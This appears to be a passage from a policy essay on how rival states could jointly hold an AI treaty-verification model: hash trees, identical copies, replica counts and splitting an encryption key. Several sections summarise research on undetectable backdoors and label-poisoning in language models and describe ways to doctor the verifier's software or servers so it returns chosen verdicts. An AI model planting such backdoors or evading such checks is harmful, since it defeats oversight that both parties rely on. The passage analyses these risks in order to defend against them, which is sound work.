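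The host could copy the weights secretly without A and B noticing. Suppose it gains *G* from the copy and would lose *C* if they found out, which happens with probability *q*. The risk of exposure deters the host only if *qC* is greater than *G*. For open seizure, *q* is practically 1. If a secret copy has a 5% chance of being discovered, *C* must be more than twenty times *G*. Discovery can also take a long time. The SWIFT programme stayed hidden from the public for nearly five years, and the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG for about fifty. The officials who ordered the copying might have retired before any penalty was imposed.

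Legal inviolability led states to hide their interference with diplomatic despatches but did not end it. According to an introductory note to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, any interference was "covert and denied if discovered" because the despatches were inviolable.

Domestic law often makes such orders easy to give. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep it secret. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that a US provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into its customers' encrypted backups. The law forbade Apple even to confirm that the order existed, and the public learned of it from a newspaper.

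A host agreement can override such laws on paper. It can exempt N's staff from them, require N to tell A and B about any order it receives, and station engineers from both rivals in the building. These measures raise *q*, but a host willing to break the ban on copying can also break the duty to report it. Making the staff unable to obey is safer. SWIFT could hand over its messages because it could read them. An order to copy the weights would yield only an unreadable file if nobody at N had the whole key and the hardware prevented operators from accessing the running model.

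## An identical copy for each rival, checked by hash

Custody by A or by N leaves at least one rival dependent on a facility it doesn't control. State A and State B can avoid this by each keeping a complete copy of the verifier. Each takes home the same agreed file, a terabyte of weights, and runs the model on its own computers. Neither trusts the other to leave its file unchanged, so they compare hashes.

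Identical copies work best for evidence that both states can see, such as satellite photographs or customs records. Each state runs the same dossier on its own copy, and if the answers differ, both know that something is wrong. Secret evidence is harder to handle. State A won't send its laboratory notebooks to a computer in state B, so a machine in A has to process them, and B needs some reason to believe that this machine is running the agreed model.

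### Hashes and hash trees

SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half of those 256 bits. The function contains no secret, so A and B can each compute it with their own software.

There are far more possible files than 256-bit numbers, so different files with the same hash must exist, but the check is secure as long as nobody can find them. If A wants a doctored verifier that matches the hash of the agreed one, the best known general method is to keep trying variants, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. If A prepares both files before the states agree on the hash, any matching pair will do, but finding one still takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far beyond the capacity of all the computers in the world. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and researchers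 did find shortcuts for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1. A and B could record hashes from two unrelated functions, so that a break in one would not matter much.

A single hash shows that two files differ but not where, so A and B use a hash tree to locate the difference. They cut the terabyte into a million pieces of one megabyte and hash each piece. They then join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which leaves half a million, and repeat this until only one hash remains, the root. This takes twenty rounds, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. If the roots in A and B differ, the engineers compare the two hashes below the root in one copy with those in the other, follow the one that doesn't match, and reach the altered megabyte in twenty steps. Either state can also prove that a particular megabyte belongs to the agreed file by sending it with twenty hashes, which take up 640 bytes.

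*The Hash Box* (Hughes, Boydston and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar device built by arms control researchers. The prototype, which cost around $100, combines the hashes of inspection photographs and other data into one root hash that all parties can confirm. The host can replace a sensitive part of the data with its hash, and the inspectors can still check the rest. A and B could keep the verifier's log of queries and verdicts in the same form.

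### Checking the terabyte

The engineers have to agree on exactly what is in the file before they hash it. If A's engineers convert their copy from two bytes per weight to one to save memory, the file halves in size and its hash changes completely, although the model behaves almost the same. Reordering the layers, or the bytes within each number, also changes the hash, so a harmless difference in format would look like tampering.

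The opposite mistake, a match between different models, is worse because it hides tampering. Gloria Z (2026) warns that a bad hashing scheme can give two significantly different models the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function, in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post written on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation. Suppose A and B hash each layer separately and then sort the hashes before combining them, so that an outside auditor can't learn the order of the layers. Anyone could then swap two layers without changing the combined hash. A hash of the bare list of numbers would also miss a change in how they are arranged, because six numbers give the same hash in two rows of three as in three rows of two. Gloria Z also warns against checking the model too early in the loading process, because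 the software could alter it after the check by converting the weights to another number format.

A sound procedure might go like this:

1. The engineers write down the order and shape of the layers, the number format and the byte order. They put this description at the start of the file so that the hash covers it.
2. They add the prompt and settings to the same hash tree.
3. They compute the root on a clean machine with two programs, one from each state, and record it in the treaty.
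4. They copy the file onto two sets of drives, and each state checks its own set before going home.

At two gigabytes per second, hashing the terabyte takes a little over eight minutes, so A and B could repeat the check every day. But A could pass a later check by copying the root from the treaty, whatever was on its drives. B should therefore send a new random number and ask for the hash of that number followed by the entire file. B can work out the right answer from its own copy. The random number has to come first, because if it came last, A could process the file once, save the half-finished calculation and delete the file.

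### What a matching hash leaves open

B would like to know four things about the verifier in A:

- The file stored in A matches the file stored in B.
- The model that A actually runs is the stored file.
- The software and settings around the model are the agreed ones.
- The model was sound when the two states took the hash.

A matching hash establishes only that the stored files match. The other three claims can all be false while every hash check succeeds.

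A can still pass B's check with the stored file while running a doctored model, as a sole custodian could. B can detect this if it can re-run the dossier on its own copy at home, but it can't re-run notebooks that it isn't allowed to see. A chip that records what it loads at startup would help, but Gloria Z points out that someone who compromises the operating system can alter files after startup, or replace shared code that other programs rely on.

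The surrounding software can change a verdict without changing the weights. For example, it could delete every page that mentions one laboratory before the model reads the dossier. Including the software in the hash tree helps only if the tree covers everything that affects the answer. A feature switch, an option typed when starting the program, or an environment variable (a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on) can escape measurement. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised such gaps, and thinks they are perhaps the most likely way for these systems to fail.

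In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) carried out an attack like this on a radiation detector similar to ones that have measured nuclear weapons. They replaced functions in a standard library that the measuring program used but left the program itself unchanged, so its hash would still have been correct. In one version, the altered code checked the time and, during the expected inspection, duplicated a random 10% of the gamma rays detected, so a weapon missing a tenth of its fissile material would have looked complete.

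To catch this, they had the inspector run the detector through a secret series of random settings before handing it over, repeat the series when it came back, and compare the results. This tests the program, libraries, settings and hardware together, and it detected both of the attacks they tried. B could do the same with a machine that A will handle, as long as the series also changes the date on the machine's clock. The test would probably miss a model that misbehaves only on dossiers about one laboratory.

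### Why two honest machines can disagree

The rounding that complicates re-runs under single custody also affects identical copies, because it makes a sum depend on the order in which a machine adds the numbers. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds the result to 1,010. An AI chip adds thousands of products for each value it computes. It divides this work among its cores in whatever way is fastest for its design, so A's and B's chips will often add in different orders.

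Suppose the verifier answers YES when its score for a violation exceeds 0.5, and a borderline dossier scores 0.5003 in A and 0.4998 in B. To avoid a dispute over such a small difference, A and B should compare scores instead of YES or NO answers and accept any difference up to an agreed tolerance. They can set the tolerance by running a few thousand harmless dossiers on both machines. Scores within the tolerance of 0.5 would count as undecided and go to human inspectors.

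Vavrek and colleagues had the same difficulty, because radioactive decay is random and no two measurements match exactly. They compared each pair of measurements with the statistic

χ²/ν = (1/J) Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ),

where pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the counts in energy channel j before and after, and J is the number of channels. Chance alone gives a value of about 1, and a much larger value suggests tampering. They note that any threshold trades false alarms against missed tampering, and that false alarms become more likely as comparisons accumulate. If one honest comparison in a thousand exceeds the tolerance, a thousand comparisons will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time.

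A tolerance also lets A cheat slightly. If honest scores can differ by 0.01, A can lower any score by nearly that much without B noticing. Because of the undecided band, a shift this small can turn a YES into an undecided result but not into a NO. If the verifier writes several pages of notes before answering, the two copies' notes may diverge, so B would have to feed A's notes into its own copy and check that its copy also rated each next word highly.

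A and B could do without a tolerance by converting the model to whole numbers, as the proof systems for custody by one rival do. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. If the agreed rules also fix every other step of the calculation, all machines that follow them will produce identical output, and any difference will mean a fault or tampering. The conversion makes the model somewhat less accurate, but for a treaty with few verdicts this seems better than arguing about rounding.

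### Flaws planted before the hash

If the agreed file contains a hidden flaw, A and B will each store a perfect copy of it. Their machines will return the same wrong verdict, so comparing the answers won't reveal the flaw. B should worry most about a backdoor, a hidden behaviour in which the model gives a chosen answer when the input contains a particular signal. If A's company trained the model, A may know the signal and could put it in the records of its secret laboratory.

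*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, are impossible to detect in practice. A dishonest trainer can put a backdoor into any classifier so that a tester who can only run inputs through it has no feasible way to find even one on which it differs from the clean version. Even after seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor, the tester can't make another such input.

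Because B would have the weights, it could do more than question the model. But Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for two simple kinds of model, no efficient test can tell a version with a backdoor from a clean one, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. That proof doesn't cover the large language models that a verifier would probably be based on, but it does mean B can't assume that a thorough enough inspection would find every flaw.

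Later work has narrowed the danger somewhat. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors planted only through the labels on training examples, which are the answers the model learns to give. Such a backdoor can't have this kind of cryptographic protection, because a defender with the weights, and with as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule that sets it off. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

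This is less reassuring for B than it sounds. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and if A is saving it for one laboratory, the backdoor may never have activated. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover other ways of planting a backdoor, such as writing it directly into the weights or tampering with the random numbers used in training.

A and B would do better to prevent the flaw than to look for it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove it followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers that several parties generate together. This might work if A and B trained the verifier from scratch, though that would be expensive. If they start from a company's finished model, they inherit any flaw already in it, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors survive further training.

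Nuclear inspectors face a similar difficulty, which *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) calls the "initialization problem". A seal can show that nobody has opened a container since the inspectors closed it, but the inspectors also have to know that they sealed a real warhead inside.

### Equipment that the other side has handled

Arms control also has a precedent for B's difficulty with the machine that reads A's secret records. An instrument that confirms a warhead is present has to operate next to it, inside the host's facility, where the instrument could record secrets and the host could rig it. NNSA (2017), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, distinguishes two checks. In certification, the host checks that the equipment is safe and won't give away secrets. In authentication, the inspector checks that nobody has altered the equipment and that its readings are true.

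Each side's private check of the equipment gives it a chance to tamper, so the other side can no longer rely on its own earlier check. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in the United States, predicts that both sides will insist on the last private inspection. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days in advance. The host could spend eight hours partly taking it apart with an inspector present, and between uses it stayed in a building the host controlled. According to Vavrek and colleagues, the inspectors' own checks mostly tested whether the neutron detectors responded to a known source. Such checks may have been enough for a simple neutron counter,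 but a server running an AI model would need more thorough ones.

One solution is random selection. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes how the host presents several identical units and the inspector picks one for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. If the units really are identical, what the inspector learns from the dismantled one also applies to the one used for the measurement.

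For the verifier, A and B could buy ten identical servers and load the agreed file onto each. A would inspect all ten in private. B would then pick two at random, one to read A's records and one to be taken apart in B. The server that read the records could never leave A, because it would have held A's secrets, but B wouldn't need it back.

Suppose A has doctored k of n servers, and B uses one and dismantles one. A succeeds if B draws a doctored server for use and a clean one for dismantling, and the probability of this is

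(k/n) × (n − k)/(n − 1).

With ten servers, A's best choice is to doctor five. It then succeeds 28% of the time, but half the time B takes home a doctored server and discovers the plot. If B dismantles three servers, A does best by doctoring two, and its chance of success falls to 13%.

These figures assume that B always recognises a doctored server. MacArthur and colleagues think complete reverse engineering is possible with enough time and access, but they were writing about radiation detectors, and an AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. Random selection also doesn't protect against a flaw that the manufacturer put into all ten servers, unless B finds the flaw when taking a server apart.

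Los Alamos's own specialists warn that the method doesn't solve every problem. B can do the slow work at home, but must still be sure that neither server has changed since the draw, and one of them is in A's building. The specialists recommend making equipment from small modules, which are easier to transport and cheaper to duplicate, though very small ones are easier to lose track of. In their 2012 procedure, they also assume that both states are committed to the agreement, which A and B can't take for granted.

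In June 2009, Russian engineers in Sarov demonstrated an instrument they had built to a Russian and American audience. According to *AVNG System Demonstration*, it had an open mode that displayed all the detector data for unclassified material, and a secure mode that showed only red or green lights for secret material. *AVNG authentication features* adds that the order of the measurements was random. A verifier could similarly show all its reasoning on invented dossiers and give only a YES or a NO on A's records. B would learn more from the open mode if A couldn't predict whether the next dossier would be invented or real.

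### The British and Norwegian exercise

In December 2010 Britain and Norway tested some of these ideas at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. They invented a treaty between a nuclear-armed state, Torland, and a state without nuclear weapons, Luvania. British staff played the hosts and Norwegians played the inspectors, who had to visit a storage building, try out seals on a warhead container, and plan how to use a radiation detector that would reveal only an agreed result. The building was not used for real dismantlement, but the hosts imitated the checkpoints and controls of a weapons site.

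Slides from the UK government (2012), apparently about the same exercise, describe a compromise in which the host would supply and operate the equipment but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection. The inspectors chose seals at random, the host attached them, and the inspectors checked that they were secure.

The inspectors could choose the seals, but Norway and the United Kingdom report that the hosts withheld the building plans and wouldn't discuss how the container was made. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether the seals or the detector would work, and they wondered whether the hosts could fake the measurement. They left without a suitable inspection strategy. The two governments concluded that both sides must consider the security of equipment from its arrival to its removal.

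This was one exercise between friendly countries, and the hosts had instructions to put security first and not to volunteer help. It still suggests that random selection isn't enough if B knows little about the room where A puts the server. In a larger British and American exercise in 2011, the teams dismantled a mock weapon containing real fissile material and again ran into the conflict between certification and authentication. According to NNSA, support then grew for developing equipment jointly, so that both sides could build their checks into the design.

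### What each rival gains and gives up

When each state holds an identical copy, neither can deny the other the verifier. If A cuts every cable to B, B can still analyse its own satellite photographs, and it doesn't depend on a host state's police or courts. A can still refuse to run its secret records through the model, but B's copy keeps working.

The two copies can also give conflicting official verdicts. If A reports NO and B reports YES on the same dossier, and the gap exceeds the tolerance, each can accuse the other of cheating. The hash lets N settle the dispute without having stored the weights. Either state can supply its file, N checks the file's root against the one in the treaty, and a clean machine runs the dossier again while both states watch.

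Both states must consent to any update, since a new version needs a new hash. This protects B from an update that A has doctored on its own, but it also lets A keep an outdated verifier in use by refusing every replacement. A might do this if it had found a way to fool the old one.

The main drawback is that A and B both have the readable weights from the first day. Each can use them for other work or practise evading the verifier in private. They cannot reverse this if the treaty collapses, because neither could prove that it had deleted every copy. They give up almost nothing if the verifier is a published model, but if it is a secret frontier model from one of A's companies, A would be giving its rival the weights that the security measures were supposed to protect, and it would probably refuse.

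## How many copies to keep

Each extra copy of the verifier makes State A and State B less likely to lose it, but it is also another place from which the terabyte of weights can be stolen. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes the same dilemma for secret keys. A key is safest in a single well-guarded location, but one breakdown, sudden death or act of sabotage can then put it out of reach. Keeping copies in several places solves that problem but increases the danger of break-ins, betrayal and human error.

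### Theft risk adds up, outage risk multiplies down

Suppose A and B keep running copies at *n* sites. Each year, each site has a probability *p* of losing the weights to a thief. It also has a probability *q* of being out of service on the day a party urgently needs a verdict, and for simplicity there is one such day a year. If the sites are independent, the chance that every site keeps the thieves out is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It follows that:

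- the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ
- the chance that every site is down is *q*ⁿ

If one copy has a 2% risk of theft (*p*) and a 5% risk of an outage (*q*), the risks are 3.96% and 0.25% with two copies, and 5.88% and 0.0125% with three. The values of *p* and *q* are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either for a treaty verifier.

A second copy seems worth keeping, since it adds 1.96 percentage points of theft risk but removes 4.75 points of outage risk. A third adds another 1.92 points of theft risk and removes only 0.24 points of outage risk, because two copies already leave little outage risk.

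Whether an extra copy is worth having also depends on how bad each event would be. If a theft costs *T* and an outage costs *O*, going from *n* copies to *n* + 1 pays only when

*O* × *q*ⁿ(1 − *q*) > *T* × *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With these inputs, a second copy is worthwhile if an outage is at least 41% as bad as a theft. A third is worthwhile only if an outage is about eight times as bad, and a fourth only if it is almost 160 times as bad. For secret weights, a theft will usually be worse than an outage because a theft, unlike an outage, is permanent. The chance of at least one theft also grows over time, reaching 18% after ten years with a single copy and 45% with three.

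Better guards would change the answer. If *p* were 0.1%, the third copy would reduce the risk of an outage by more than twice as much as it raised the risk of theft.

### Events that take down every site

Multiplying the outage probabilities is legitimate only if the sites fail for unrelated reasons. A war or a faulty software update could take all of them down together. If an event of this kind has probability *c*, and each site otherwise fails on its own with probability *r*, the chance that every site is down becomes

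*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as A and B add copies, but *c* does not change, so the total cannot fall below *c*.

Reliability engineers often describe such events with a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting the whole group. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, give typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values for components that share their surroundings, design or maintenance. If 10% of each site's outage risk is shared, *c* is 0.5% and *r* is about 4.5%.

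| Copies | At least one theft | All down, independent sites | All down, with a 0.5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.96% | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 5.88% | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 7.76% | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

With three copies, the common cause makes a total outage about 40 times as likely as the simple formula implies, and adding a fourth copy barely reduces that risk.

The risk has a true floor only if some event would be certain to hit every site if it occurred. Lagos and Ávila also describe a milder model in which a shock knocks out each component with some fixed probability. If a cyberattack reached each site half the time, every extra copy would halve the risk from it, which is still much less than the twentyfold reduction from independent sites.

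In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", which are meant to fail separately. Six months later, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand. A customer with copies in every Bahraini zone and nowhere else lost them all. Customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026).

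Common causes matter in peacetime too. For *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, Ford, Labelle and colleagues followed Google's main storage system for a year and found that about 37% of machine failures came in bursts, with machines failing within two minutes of one another. They then modelled the time until every copy of a piece of data was unavailable. Going from two copies to three would multiply that time by about 2,700 if failures were independent, but only by 46 with the real pattern of failures.

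In the same model, four copies divided between two data centres lasted about 77 times as long as four in one. Ford and colleagues assumed that different data centres fail independently, which is reasonable for Google in an ordinary year but doubtful for A and B in a war. Even so, a second copy in a distant country probably adds more protection than a third and fourth nearby.

Nath, Yu and colleagues (2006), in *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from three records of real server failures. Under majority voting, even doubling or tripling the number of copies helped little beyond a certain point. The largest 1% of correlated failures had the dominant effect on availability and seemed the hardest to predict. Unlike most of those servers, a verifier might have an enemy who wants all its copies down on a particular day, so its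 shared risk could be well above the usual 10%.

Shared weaknesses affect theft differently. If all the sites run the same software, so that a thief who can enter one can enter them all, the chance of at least one theft stays at 2% however many copies there are. A and B could use different software at each site to make a total outage less likely, but Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003), in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, point out that this raises the chance that at least one site has an exploitable flaw, and a thief needs to enter only the weakest site. If two sites each have a 1% chance of a theft and a third has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one theft is 11.8%, nearly all of it from the third site.

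### Counting availability separately for each side

The formulas so far cover only outages that affect every state. But a site can be working and still be useless to a rival that is denied access. If A keeps all three copies on its own soil and refuses B access, B has no verifier, while A's chance of having none is 0.0125%. For B, A's refusal is a common cause of failure because it makes every copy in A unavailable at once.

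A and B should each count only the copies held outside the other state. Putting a probability of refusal, say 10%, into the formula would understate the risk, because a state chooses when to refuse and will probably do so when the verdict matters most.

The table applies this rule to five arrangements. It leaves out events that could affect several copies at once, assumes that neutral hosts keep serving both sides, and counts only thefts by outsiders.

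| Where the copies are | At least one theft | A has no verifier if B refuses access | B has no verifier if A refuses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in A | 5.88% | 0.0125% | 100% |
| Two in A, one in B | 5.88% | 0.25% | 5% |
| One in A, one in B | 3.96% | 5% | 5% |
| One each in A, B and N | 5.88% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| One in each of two neutral states | 3.96% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

A copy on neutral ground protects both rivals, while a copy on one rival's soil protects only that rival. Two neutral copies therefore give A and B the same protection as one copy each in A, B and N, with a third less theft risk. They also keep readable weights out of both rivals' buildings, where the rivals could copy them.

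Which copies are useful also depends on the kind of evidence. A won't send its laboratory notebooks to a machine in B, so only copies in A or on neutral ground can be used to read them.

### Why copies help integrity and hurt secrecy

Keeping several copies helps to expose tampering as well as survive outages. If there are only two copies and they disagree, custodians can tell that something is wrong but not which copy is at fault. With three, if two agree, custodians can also identify the one that differs. Yin and colleagues note that, in general, a set of 2*g* + 1 copies can outvote *g* faulty ones among them.

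Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of giving the same false verdict. With two copies, both give it only once in 10,000 cases, so comparing them nearly always exposes a false verdict. With three copies and a majority vote, the result is wrong about three times in 10,000. Voting is therefore slightly worse at catching tampering than stopping whenever two copies disagree, but it gives the parties an answer even when one copy disagrees with the others.

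Extra copies weaken secrecy, though, because one breach at any site exposes the weights and the honest sites can do nothing about it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 analysis on the Ethereum research forum ethresear.ch, contrasts integrity with confidentiality in networks of computers with trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor meant to hide code and data from the machine's operator. Its author, who works on such a network at the company Ritual, argues that integrity guarantees "stack" as more operators run the same work, because a single honest operator who notices a discrepancy can flag it. For confidentiality, each operator who holds the secret is another single point of failure.

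Spreading the operators across countries doesn't solve this. The analysis argues that if every site has the full secret, one compromised jurisdiction is enough to expose it. Its example is the national security letter, a US demand for records that usually comes with a gag order. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The example is a little strained, because American law limits these letters to certain kinds of records and the government couldn't use one to make a company hand over a model. But the argument holds for any host country whose law permits a secret order to copy the model, and adding a second such host gives a second government the chance to issue one.

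Yin and colleagues found a partial way round the asymmetry. They placed a "privacy firewall", a set of filtering machines, between the servers that do the work and everyone else. The filters discard any reply that lacks enough matching replies from other servers, so a corrupted server can't leak secrets in its answers. With the firewall, their prototype was 16% slower on one benchmark than an earlier system that had no firewall. A similar filter could ensure that the verifier's sites send out only an agreed YES or NO, but it wouldn't stop a technician from walking out with a drive.

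Majority voting is also of limited use to A and B. If the copies are in A, B and N, then A and B will presumably disagree in any serious dispute, and N will have the deciding vote. If N secretly sides with A, they will outvote B's honest copy. A and B don't need a permanent third copy to settle a dispute, because they can re-run the evidence on a clean machine with a file that matches the treaty's hash. If they wipe the machine afterwards, the third copy is exposed to theft for a day instead of years.

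### Live copies, offline backups and stolen copies

A live copy can take over at once when another fails, and anyone can compare its verdicts with those of the other copies. But it gives a thief more to attack than a stored copy does, because its weights have to be readable in the machine's memory while it runs, and the machine has to accept evidence from outside.

An offline backup, a drive in a vault with no network connection, can't be used to detect false verdicts while it is switched off, though engineers can start it up to re-run a suspicious one. It is also harder to steal than a live copy. If its yearly theft risk is 0.5%, compared with 2% for a live copy, then one live copy and one backup have a combined risk of 2.49%, against 3.96% for two live copies. Encrypting the drive lowers the risk further, as long as the key is kept somewhere else.

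The delay in starting a backup matters little for a treaty. At Google, fewer than 10% of machine outages lasted longer than 15 minutes, so most failures would be over after a short wait. If the treaty promises an answer within 72 hours and engineers can start the backup in 48, the backup counts as available. An offline backup would also have saved the data that AWS customers lost, provided it was stored far from the Gulf. For a verifier with secret weights, one live copy in a neutral state and one offline backup in another therefore seem better than three live copies.

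Backups need checking. Ford and colleagues report that between one in a million and one in ten million older blocks of data in Google's storage system no longer matched their original checksums. If the million pieces of the verifier's terabyte decayed at a similar rate, at least one bad piece would be quite likely. The hash tree would locate it and another copy could supply the replacement, which is a good reason to keep at least two copies.

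After a known theft, the number of copies to keep depends on whether the thief publishes the weights. If the thief does, another copy can't reduce secrecy any further, and A and B can add as many as they find useful. Extra copies still protect against outages and reveal tampering, because publication doesn't alter the official file or its hash. If the thief keeps the weights private, an extra copy could still let a second thief in, so the risk of theft still counts against adding one. In either case, A and B have to replace the verifier at every site to restore secrecy.

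A stolen copy can even help to detect tampering, though only the thief can use it this way. If B has secretly taken the weights from a site in A and they match the treaty's hash, B can re-run A's verdicts on any evidence B has. B would have to admit the theft to present the result as proof.

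## Splitting the key among several holders

Extra copies of the verifier increase the risk of theft because anyone who breaks into a storage site can read the copy there. An encrypted copy is useless without the key, so State A and State B could encrypt the terabyte of weights, store it in several countries and concentrate on guarding the key. But any party that holds the whole key, such as A or the neutral party N, can read the verifier.

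In 1979 the cryptographers Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently found ways to split a secret into shares for several holders, according to LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing*. The holders can recover the secret only by combining a minimum number of shares, called the threshold. In a two-of-three split, any two holders can recover the key, but one alone can't.

### A two-of-three split by hand

Shamir's method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point. Suppose the secret is 7. A machine picks a random slope, say 3, and computes points on the line y = 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, a point the machine gives to nobody. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means dividing by 11 and keeping the remainder, so 13 becomes 2.

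- A receives the point at x = 1, which is 7 + 3 = 10.
- B receives the point at x = 2, which is 7 + 6 = 13, or 2.
- N receives the point at x = 3, which is 7 + 9 = 16, or 5.

A and N recover the secret by combining their shares. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the line goes from 10 to 5, a change of −5, or 6 modulo 11. Dividing 6 by the two steps gives a slope of 3, and going back one step from A's point to x = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

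By itself, A knows only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the eleven possible secrets. The machine chose the slope at random, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely and A has learned nothing about the secret. No faster computer or mathematical discovery can change this. Cutting a 256-bit key into three pieces would be much less secure, because two holders together would have to guess only the remaining 85 bits or so.

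For a threshold of k, the machine uses a curve instead of a line:

q(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (modulo a prime p),

where s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Any k points determine the curve. With k − 1 points, every value of s still fits exactly one curve, so the holders have "complete uncertainty" about the secret, as Karnin, Greene and Hellman put it in *On Secret Sharing Systems*. For a 256-bit key, p would be a prime slightly above 2²⁵⁶, and each share would take up about 32 bytes.

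Shamir contrasts this with an older puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, one for each group of five that must not be able to open the cabinet, and every scientist has to carry 252 keys.

### Splitting the key, not the weights

A and B could split the weights themselves in this way, but every share would be as large as the secret. Three shares would take up three terabytes, and the holders would have to send two of them to the machine for each recovery. It is more practical to encrypt the weights and split only the key:

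1. On a clean machine, engineers from A and B each supply random bits, and the machine combines them into a 256-bit key that neither side could have predicted.
2. The machine encrypts the weights with AES-256, a version of the most widely used cipher.
3. It splits the key into shares, each short enough to print on a card.
4. The engineers destroy the machine's storage, because it has held both the key and the readable weights.
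5. They copy the encrypted file to as many sites as they like.

If five sites each have an independent 5% chance of being out of service, the chance that all five are down at once is about three in ten million. A thief who breaks into one of them gets a terabyte of data that looks like random noise. A secret order to copy everything in N's vault would yield only that same data and at most one share of the key.

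However, A and B can't recall encrypted copies if someone later breaks the cipher, and AI models have begun to find flaws in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a new attack on a shortened version of AES. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson notes that the attack covers seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and doesn't threaten the full cipher. AES-256 has fourteen rounds. Aumasson thinks the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be more significant.

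On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected methods, but they said the US government's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses. Those standards cover exchanging keys and signing messages, so the weak methods probably do the same jobs and aren't ciphers like AES. A and B should therefore send the shares by courier instead of over an ordinary secure connection.

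If someone broke the encryption ten years from now, it would matter mainly if A and B still used the same verifier, because a thief could then practise evading it. That is a reason to keep the encrypted copies in guarded buildings and not post them online.

### Theft, loss and a void election

Suppose each holder independently has a 10% chance of a thief copying their share and a 10% chance of losing it. In a three-of-three split, a thief needs every share, so the chance of the key being stolen is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But the key is lost if any holder loses their share, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

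Suppose each holder independently has a 10% chance of having their share stolen and a 10% chance of losing it. In a two-of-three split, a thief needs at least two shares, and the chance of getting them is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The key is lost only if at least two holders lose their shares, which is also 2.8% likely. With a single holder, both risks would be 10%. Splitting the key can therefore reduce the risk of both theft and loss, whereas adding readable copies makes loss less likely but theft more likely.

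Shamir recommends n = 2k − 1 shares for a threshold of k, which means that a thief needs k shares to steal the key and the loss of any k shares destroys it. A three-of-five split follows this rule, and its risks of theft and loss are each about 0.9%. These figures are too low if one break-in can expose several shares. In the 2022 theft from the Ronin cryptocurrency network, for example, the thieves needed five keys, and one company ran four of them.

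If the key is lost, every encrypted copy of the verifier becomes useless. If the company that built the model still has the original, A and B can encrypt it again. Otherwise they have to build and approve a new verifier, perhaps while one of them is under suspicion.

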